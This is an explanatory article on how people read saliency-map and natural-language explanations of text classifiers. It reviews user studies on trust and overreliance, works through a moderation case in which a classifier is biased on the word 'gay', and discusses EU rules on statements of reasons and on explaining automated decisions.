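- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning got higher ratings.
- The same shade got a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker.
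- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of a word's meaning on the ratings matters most to anyone looking for shortcuts. The workers seem to have confused what was important to the model with what would have been important to them. One worker rated the importance of a full stop highlighted in red at only 3 out of 7, unsure why it would matter "even though the AI coded it as red color". A classifier that has learned a shortcut may well rely on a token like that, and this worker would have discounted the evidence.

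Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, then with 60 new English-speaking workers and real scores from Integrated Gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. The other effects appeared in some studies but not in others. For example, capitalised words got higher ratings only in the German study, where every noun has a capital letter.

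The words next to a highlighted word also change how people read it. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran a similar study with 100 crowdworkers and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They wanted to know, for instance, whether the colour of "New" affects how important "York" seems. With random scores, people rated a word as more important when the word on its left was darker, if the two formed a common phrase and the rated word had a medium shade. If the two didn't form a phrase, the effect reversed.

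With SHAP scores, the neighbour that affected a word's rating was the one to its right in the same phrase. It could raise or lower the rating, depending on the word's own shade. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. Since the direction varies, a designer can't cancel the effect with one simple rule. The results support highlighting whole phrases instead of single words, though Jacovi and colleagues didn't test that.

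There is no correct rating for a given shade of red, so these studies can show that irrelevant properties shift people's ratings, but none of them can show how often those shifts lead a reader to a wrong conclusion about a classifier.

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tried two remedies. One replaced the colours with a bar chart in which every word had a bar of the same width, which removed the effect of word length. The other used the ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, and lightened or darkened them to compensate. The corrected colours stopped the ratings from drifting upwards over time, but replaced the distortion from word length with a new one. Most of the other distortions survived both remedies, including the effect of darker words elsewhere in the sentence, which the researchers had expected the bars to fix.

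Bars are probably safer than corrected colours because they show the real scores. The colour correction changes the scores based on how one group of crowdworkers read reviews.

### Predicting the classifier

A reader who interprets a saliency map correctly may still be unable to predict what the classifier will do next. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new examples without explanations. LIME helped with tabular data, but none of the five clearly helped with text. Participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned.

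Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, designed a study to get around the memory problem. Their classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are right only about 60% of the time on this task, compared with 90% for the BERT classifier, so participants couldn't rely only on their own judgement of the review. In the training rounds, they guessed the classifier's label and then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident. The prediction and the highlights changed as they typed. A test round without highlights followed every two training rounds.

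The first classifier was a simple logistic regression, for which the highlights showed the actual learned weights. The second was BERT, with highlights from LIME or Integrated Gradients. For the logistic regression, the results were:

| | Without highlights | With highlights in training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses of the label | 53.1% | 54.5% |
| Labels changed by editing, in training | 8.2% | 36.7% |
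| Labels changed by editing, in test rounds | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Fall in the model's confidence, in test rounds | 5.9 points | 8.9 points |

While the highlights were visible, participants were more than four times as likely to change the label. Most of that advantage disappeared once the highlights were gone, although these participants still lowered the model's confidence somewhat more than the others. With BERT, highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients did not improve participants' label guesses or edits in the test rounds.

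Arora and colleagues did help participants with BERT by training a logistic regression to imitate it and listing the words with the largest weights. With this list, people edited the reviews much more effectively. The list describes what BERT tends to do across all reviews. Readers of saliency maps have to work out that pattern from one review at a time, and twenty training reviews were apparently not enough for that.

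Later results for sentences are more encouraging. Hong and Roth's experiment with yes-or-no questions also tested people, who predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately when they had its explanation of the original answer. Without the explanation, people tended to assume that the model would give the same answer again. The explanation corrected this, especially when the model's first answer had been wrong. It also made people more confident.

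This doesn't show that sentences are better than highlights. Hong and Roth's participants predicted the answer to an edited version of the question that had been explained, which is easier than applying what they learned to a completely new text. The Feldhus reader study did compare the two forms on the same predictions, and the sentences that readers found easiest didn't consistently make their guesses more accurate. Much of the other recent evidence comes from language models standing in for human readers, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation.

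### Liking and trusting an explanation

Readers clearly prefer sentences. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with a label of "fake" or "genuine" and two explanations. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave reasons in a short bulleted list. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (sentences much better). The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average preference divided by its standard deviation, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large:

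| Quality | Average preference | Effect size *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| Satisfying | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Increases trust | 1.22 | 1.19 |
| Helps with the decision | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Persuasive | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Takes less mental effort | 0.83 | 0.66 |

The six advantages are hardly separate, because participants seem to have formed one general impression and expressed it in most of their answers. The correlation between satisfaction and ease of understanding was 0.99, and trust and help with the decision were almost as closely related. Only mental effort was clearly distinct.

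A more serious problem is that the highlights and the sentences came from different models. The highlights came from a classifier built to detect fake reviews. ChatGPT generated the sentences to explain its own classification of each review, and it received nothing from the other classifier. The researchers based ChatGPT's instructions on cues that ten people had mentioned in interviews about how they recognise fake reviews, such as excessive detail, a promotional tone and contradictions. They then used a second prompt to ask for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation".

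The study therefore compared explanations of two different systems, one of which the researchers had designed to match what people already believed. Naveed and colleagues say that they did not measure faithfulness. Their result is good evidence that people prefer plausible reasons to unexplained highlights, but it is not evidence that sentences explain a classifier better. A shopping site that put such sentences next to its own classifier's labels would give customers a second opinion about the review and present it as the reason for the label.

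ChatGPT had also labelled all the test reviews correctly, so the study couldn't show whether people would have been just as satisfied with good reasons for a wrong label. The cues themselves may be unreliable. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished, but learned during the interview that they aren't always. An explanation based on such beliefs would tend to reinforce them.

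Still, the sentences could express things that highlights can't. One review described the same product as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction, which any reader could check. Highlighting "daughter" and "son" would not have explained the problem. Several participants asked for both forms together, and one wanted a short note beside each highlight explaining why it was relevant.

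Ratings like these are a poor substitute for measuring what people can do. Hase and Bansal found that participants' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. People can also misjudge the classifier itself. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports two experiments in which people gave feedback to a text classifier, in some cases by correcting its list of the most relevant words. Whatever kind of feedback they gave, participants thought the classifier was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy never changed. In a similar experiment with images, participants thought the system was getting worse when its accuracy was constant.

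### Making correct decisions

Some people care less about the classifier than about getting the answer right. In an early study, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Lai and Tan asked crowdworkers to pick out fake hotel reviews with varying amounts of help from a model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) analyses three kinds of help on this task: similar reviews as examples, highlights from LIME, and highlights on random words. All three improved people's decisions. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so something other than such information must have caused at least some of the improvement.

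The same analysis suggests that examples and LIME highlights could add useful information for detecting fake reviews, which people do badly by themselves. Most people can tell whether a text is positive by reading it, which is presumably why nearly every type of explanation added almost nothing to what they could do alone when judging sentiment. The only exception was one type of explanation used with book reviews.

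An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students answered visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI system's answer, and then saw either a written explanation or a heatmap over the picture. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

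Overall accuracy can hide overreliance, so in two larger experiments Cohen and colleagues separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. They measured error recovery, the share of wrong AI answers that a participant rejects in favour of the correct one. In the first experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles with or without help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, and those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer recovered from 37.5%. This is not strong evidence against explanations, because the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (*p* = .055) and each group had only 20 people. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly among the groups that had help.

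The second experiment gave 80 students logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. The AI was again right 60% of the time:

| What the students saw | Accepted the AI's correct answers | Recovered from its errors | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
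| Answer and an explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped students both to accept correct answers and to reject wrong ones, and this time the differences were significant. The students who saw these explanations were the only group that did better than the AI alone, but they still failed to correct more than half of its errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal problems better than visual ones. But the two experiments also used different AI models, so they can't establish why the results differed. Another possible reason is that an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. A student who reads a bad reason for an answer can reread the passage and notice that the reasoning doesn't follow.

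*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, reports a study in which participants had no way of checking the answer. Chains of thought and explanations written after the answer made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. The only format that helped them tell right answers from wrong ones was a "dual explanation", which presents arguments for both sides.

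### Evidence beside the explanation

If readers need something to check an explanation against, being able to see the evidence should matter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking 162 people to verify facts, such as where a study took place or what it found, that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only a language model's explanation of the answer.

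| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in overall accuracy are small and not statistically significant. The acceptance rates reveal much more. Let $a$ be the share of answers that people accepted, $c$ their overall accuracy and $w$ the share of answers that were wrong. Then the share of wrong answers that they accepted is

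$$f = \frac{a - c + w}{2w}$$

With $w = 0.3$, people accepted about 26% of the wrong answers when they had the full article, about 19% when they had the three paragraphs, and about 60% when they had the explanation. This difference was not visible in overall accuracy because people with the explanation also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which outnumbered the wrong ones.

The explanations had an unfair advantage, however. The prompt instructed the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model's output sometimes contradicted a wrong answer, but mostly supported the answer it was given. The experiment is therefore quite a good guide to what happens when a company uses a language model to justify a classifier's label, but a poor guide to what an honest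 checker would do.

The effect also depended on the kind of answer. Irons and colleagues found no difference in accuracy for simple facts such as a location, but the explanation group did worse than the group with the full article when the answer was a list or a summary, which takes more work to check.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave readers explanations and evidence together. They asked 208 people to imagine they were fact-checkers and showed each of them eight claims. An AI system labelled every claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its labels were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the label or do more research, and they could open two documents containing the evidence the AI had used.

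One group got verdict explanations, which gave reasons for the label. Another got uncertainty explanations, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted and how this affected the AI's certainty. The third group saw only the label and the percentage:

| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's label when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
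| Used the AI's label when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the label (*p* = .164), and it made no more difference when the label was wrong than when it was right. Participants didn't give their own verdict on the claims, so the study has no ordinary measure of accuracy. But if we count using a correct label and doing more research on a wrong one as good decisions, the three groups made good decisions 68.3%, 69.6% and 68.7% of the time. Still, people who read the verdict explanations rated them more useful than the third group rated the bare label and percentage.

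Warren and colleagues think that access to the evidence prevented the overreliance that explanations had caused in other studies. This is plausible and fits the results of Irons and colleagues, whose explanation group couldn't see the article. But all three of Warren's groups could open the evidence, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of that access. A fourth group with explanations but no evidence would have shown whether access made the difference.

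Participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source, and 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that gave links to outside sources, people clicked on them only 10 to 28% of the time, so putting the evidence on the same screen probably helps. But participants who had an explanation were less likely to read everything. Readers can also misjudge the evidence. The documents didn't name their sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

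The evidence a reader needs depends on the claim. A moderator can check "this comment insults the neighbours" by reading the comment. Checking "the classifier flagged this comment because of the insult" requires the classifier's labels for edited versions of the comment. Arora's participants could make such edits and watch the prediction change, yet their guesses about new reviews were only slightly better than chance. Access to the classifier may let people test one claim about it without teaching them how it works.

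### When highlights do better

These studies used different tasks and models, so a comparison of the two forms can only be rough:

| Outcome | Highlights | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | Lower ratings | Higher ratings, even if the reasons don't come from the classifier |
| Trust | Less than with sentences | Often increases, sometimes for wrong answers too |
| Predicting the model | Little help with new texts | Some help with edited versions of the same input |
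| Correct decisions | Some help on tasks that people find hard | Large gains on LSAT questions, none on puzzles, and more missed errors when readers can't see the source |

Highlights work better than sentences when single words decide the class. Naveed and colleagues chose fake reviews partly because genuine and fake ones use much the same vocabulary. They say highlighting works better for tasks such as sentiment or hate speech, where certain words are typical of one class. Arora's logistic regression is the extreme case because it only adds up word weights. Participants who could see that model's highlights changed the label in 36.7% of reviews, and a paragraph of explanation would have added little.

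The other advantage of highlights is speed. They are already in the text, so the reader doesn't have to read a separate paragraph and find the words it refers to. They also take up no extra space on a phone. A few of Naveed's participants said speed was the one thing they liked about highlights.

The best evidence on how explanations affect speed comes from professional moderators. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with labelled highlights. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and a protected characteristic, and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

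The policy rule made no difference to the moderators' speed. Most said they looked at it only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it. The labelled highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds, which adds up to about 18 minutes over 800 posts. Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly, even on posts where the explanation was wrong. Calabrese and colleagues mention an earlier study in which wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about a post, so experienced moderators may be harder to mislead.

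Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with labelled highlights, 13 showed no significant change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all worked with the highlights first, before they were used to the posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the labelled highlights to the policy rule.

Labelled highlights combine the two forms. They show where to look, as a saliency map does, and also give a short reason why the phrase matters, which is what Naveed's participants found missing. But they describe how a post breaks a policy, not how a classifier reached its decision. In this study they came from human annotators, and the researchers had corrected some of them by hand. The best model available at the time produced them with an F1 score of only 53%. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct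 labels that it finds. Calabrese and colleagues decided that the model was too unreliable for the experiment, so they did not test a classifier's own explanations, and the 7.4% is an estimate of what good explanations could save.

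## Choosing an explanation for the person who needs it

Suppose the platform's fine-tuned classifier again gives the comment "My gay neighbours are idiots about parking" a probability of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.5, and the platform removes it automatically. Its rules ban attacks on people for belonging to a social group but allow ordinary rudeness. The author complains, and an employee investigates. The numbers are fictional.

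### The map, the edits and two sentences

The employee starts with a saliency map. Integrated Gradients, with an empty comment as the baseline, gives these scores for the gap between the "toxic" and "not toxic" logits:

My (0.2) gay (1.9) neighbours (−0.4) are (0.1) idiots (1.1) about (0.1) parking (−0.2)

The scores add up to 2.8, which is correct, because the gap is −0.5 for the empty comment and 2.3 for the real one. "Gay" has the highest score and is therefore the first word to test. The map doesn't show whether the comment would have stayed up without it, so the employee runs the classifier on edited versions:

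| Comment | Probability of "toxic" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My gay neighbours are idiots about parking | 0.91 | Removed |
| My next-door neighbours are idiots about parking | 0.36 | Stays up |
| My straight neighbours are idiots about parking | 0.39 | Stays up |
| My gay neighbours are lovely about parking | 0.78 | Removed |
| My next-door neighbours are lovely about parking | 0.03 | Stays up |

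The insult raises the probability, but not enough to get a comment removed unless the comment also contains the word "gay". With that word, even a compliment goes over the threshold. The "straight" version stays up, so the classifier isn't reacting to every mention of the neighbours' sexuality.

A template would turn the map into this: "The words 'gay' and 'idiots' counted most towards the label 'toxic'. Together they make up 75% of the total score, ignoring signs." This describes the map accurately, but many readers would conclude that the classifier had recognised an insult against gay people. Removing the compliment gave strong evidence that it hadn't.

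A language model given the comment, the label and the map might write: "The comment demeans gay people by calling them idiots, which breaks the rule against attacks on social groups." This explanation includes the two highest-scoring words and gets both signs right, so a reader who checked it against the map would find little wrong. But the comment is a complaint about some neighbours' parking, and the explanation misdescribes it as an attack on gay people. It also implies that the classifier would not flag a compliment. It is more dangerous than an explanation that omits "gay", because the map seems to confirm it.

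### What to tell each reader

The employee could write this to the developer:

> The current model uses "gay" as a shortcut. Replacing it with "next-door" lowers the probability of "toxic" from 0.91 to 0.36, and a compliment containing "gay" gets 0.78. Integrated Gradients (empty baseline, logit gap) ranks "gay" first. In an earlier test, this method found a planted word in 97 of 100 comments. The next steps are to test other group names and to search the training data for harmless comments that contain them and are labeled "toxic".

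For the moderator, a fluent explanation of the flag could make a mistake look right, so it is safer to show only the comment, the rule and an error rate:

> The classifier flagged this comment automatically. Rule 4 bans attacks on people for belonging to a social group but allows ordinary rudeness. In last month's check, moderators disagreed with 12% of all flags, and with 40% of flags on comments that mention gay people.

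The moderators who supply those percentages should judge the comments without seeing the classifier's label. Otherwise their own overreliance would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

For the auditor, the platform tests many comments in pairs:

> We wrote a "gay" and a "next-door" version of each of 300 comments. Two moderators independently judged both versions of every comment acceptable. The classifier flagged 48 of the "gay" versions (16%) and 9 of the "next-door" versions (3%). In 42 pairs it flagged only the "gay" version, and in 3 pairs only the "next-door" version. The appendix gives the results for all 12 group names we tested.

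If the word made no difference, the chance of a split as uneven as 42 to 3 would be less than one in a million. The test uses acceptable comments because it has to count mistakes. As El Kacemi and colleagues point out, a model can give two groups the same label equally often and still make more errors about one of them. They also cite a study by Brandl and colleagues in which methods for reducing bias did not consistently produce fairer models, so the auditor should repeat the test after the developer tries to fix the classifier.

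This test needs no information about who wrote the comments. Finding out whether the platform removes more comments *by* gay people would require data on users' sexual orientation, which EU law specially protects. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) now allows companies to process such data to detect and correct bias in any AI system, but only in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary.

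If the moderator decides that the comment is acceptable, the message to the author could be:

> An automated system removed your comment as toxic without anyone reading it first. A moderator has now reviewed it, found that it breaks no rule and restored it. In our tests, the system left the comment up when we replaced "gay" with "next-door", so the word "gay" seems to have caused the removal. This is a fault in our system, and you don't need to change your wording. A staff member wrote this message, using the moderator's decision and four tests of edited comments.

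If the moderator decides that the comment breaks a rule, the message should give the moderator's reason and attribute it to the moderator. Presenting that reason as the cause of the automatic removal would be false. Naming the word that triggered the system also shows people how to get around it. That does little harm when the comment was acceptable, but after a real violation the platform may prefer to leave the tests out of the message.

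The message is short because research cited by Naveed and colleagues suggests that too much detail overwhelms people, though too little can seem unhelpful or misleading.

### A table of choices

| Question asked | Form that answers it | Check first | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: what did the classifier react to? | Saliency map and edited comments | The scoring method passes its tests, and the edits confirm the top words | Method, baseline, output explained, model version, edits tried |
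| Moderator: does the comment break the rules? | The comment, the rule and an error rate | The rate comes from recent, similar comments | That the flag is automatic, and how the platform measured the rate |
| Auditor: does the classifier treat a group differently? | Error rates for paired comments | Each pair differs only in the group's name, and people have agreed on the right label | Who chose the comments, and every name tested, including those that made no difference |
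| Author: why did you remove this, and what can I do? | A few sentences with the rule, the cause if known and the way to appeal | A person has confirmed the decision, and the edits support any stated cause | Who or what wrote the sentences, from what, and how anyone tested them |
| Anyone, when the tests find no cause | The evidence and the error rate | Someone has tried reasonable edits | That the cause is unknown, and what the investigation tried |

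Disclosure matters most for sentences, because a reader can't tell from the wording where they came from. An honest note under the language model's explanation would read, "A language model wrote this from the comment, the label and a saliency map. Nobody tested it on the classifier." The note would warn a careful reader, but the platform shouldn't send the explanation even with the note, because the edits contradict it.

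### When to give only the evidence and the error rate

Sometimes the investigation finds no cause. Suppose the classifier gives a 400-word post about a local election a 0.56 probability of being toxic. Removing the three highest-scoring words lowers this no more than removing three random words. Several edits each move the probability slightly, none reverses the label convincingly, and a retrained copy of the classifier labels the post "not toxic". A sentence that named a cause would be a guess. A better note to the moderator would be:

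> The classifier flagged this post with a probability of 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5. We could not find out which part of the post caused the flag. In a check of 200 flags between 0.5 and 0.6, moderators disagreed with 90.

The moderator can then read the post and apply the rules. An error rate of 45% is also a good reason not to remove such posts automatically. But the author of a removed post needs more than this note. Somebody has to explain which rule the post breaks, and if nobody can, the platform should restore it. In the European Union, the explanation is a legal duty.

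### The statement of reasons

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, whose text the Council of the EU publishes, applies to companies that host users' content. When they remove or demote something because it is illegal or breaks their terms, they must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The user doesn't have to ask for it, and the company must provide it no later than the day the restriction starts. There are exceptions, for example for deceptive commercial content in bulk and for users whose contact details the company doesn't have. The statement must include at least:

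- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether automated tools detected the content or played a part in the decision;
- the law or the rule in question, and why the content breaks it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

The explanation must also be precise enough for the user to challenge the decision effectively. Saliency scores would not meet these requirements, because they don't name a rule or explain how the comment breaks it. A free-text reason can include all the required information.

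The article leaves it unclear whether that reason has to be faithful to the classifier. Someone could explain why a comment breaks a rule without knowing anything about the software that flagged it. But the statement must also give the facts "relied on in taking the decision". If the platform removed the parking comment automatically, one could argue that those facts include the classifier's response to "gay", in which case the language model's explanation would be wrong. The platform could reply that it relied only on the flag and the rule.

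An early court case concerned missing information. In 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an automated system at X flagged a post by Danny Mekić as a possible violation of X's policy against child abuse. X then restricted his account without telling him (a "shadow ban"), and he found out when other users couldn't find his account. The translated judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024) quotes a letter in which X acknowledged that the post had not broken its rules.

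In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court awarded Mekić damages. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls this the first ruling he knows of on shadow banning and Article 17. *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that the court found X had not given a clear and specific statement of reasons. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court did not order X to send another statement because X had by then supplied information about the restriction.

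The Digital Services Act also requires most providers to publish a yearly report that includes indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. In the parking case, an overall figure could easily hide the difference between 12% and 40% in the note to the moderator. The Act also requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that on 30 November the European Commission gave Meta four months to simplify its procedures for such complaints.

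### The logic of an automated decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, so it was an unfaithful explanation of the assessment.

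An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores the formula had produced. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead required the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and intelligibly. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, like the table of edited comments. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much she may see.

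A bare list of saliency scores would probably fail this standard, since most people couldn't tell from it how the decision came about or what would have changed it. The Court did not rule on such a list, but a short list with a plain explanation and the results of some edits would be more likely to meet the standard. A free-text reason is acceptable only if it describes what the system actually did, so the language model's explanation of the parking comment would fail even if it were clearly written. The Austrian court also asked whether the person must receive enough information to check that the explanation is true, but the Court did not answer directly.

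It is also uncertain whether removing one comment affects its author significantly enough for this right to apply. Courts have applied it to shadow bans, but hiding a whole account is a much more serious restriction than removing a remark about parking. In a separate case under the GDPR, the Amsterdam court ordered X to tell Mekić which factors its automated system had considered. An appeal court also ruled in his favour, and MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports a penalty of €4,000 for every day X fails to comply. A court in Ghent found that Meta had failed to explain the logic of its automated decisions.

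### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions that a human helps make.

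The right covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, but not comment moderation, so the person who wrote the parking comment has no claim under Article 86. A job applicant whose letter went through a text classifier might have one.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the final version of the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. It did not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, but the postponed rules include those that classify a system as high-risk. For systems already in use before that date, the Act will also generally apply only if their design changes significantly afterward, although those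 intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The wording therefore leaves room for a company to argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 yet.

A list of scores would not satisfy Article 86 by itself, because it doesn't show how the organisation used the classifier's output. A free-text explanation can show this if its writer knows the procedure. For example, a company could tell the applicant, "A classifier ranked your application 212th out of 300, and the recruiter read only the first 50." That describes the system's role clearly without naming any words that affected the ranking. It is still unclear whether the "main elements" of the decision include those words.
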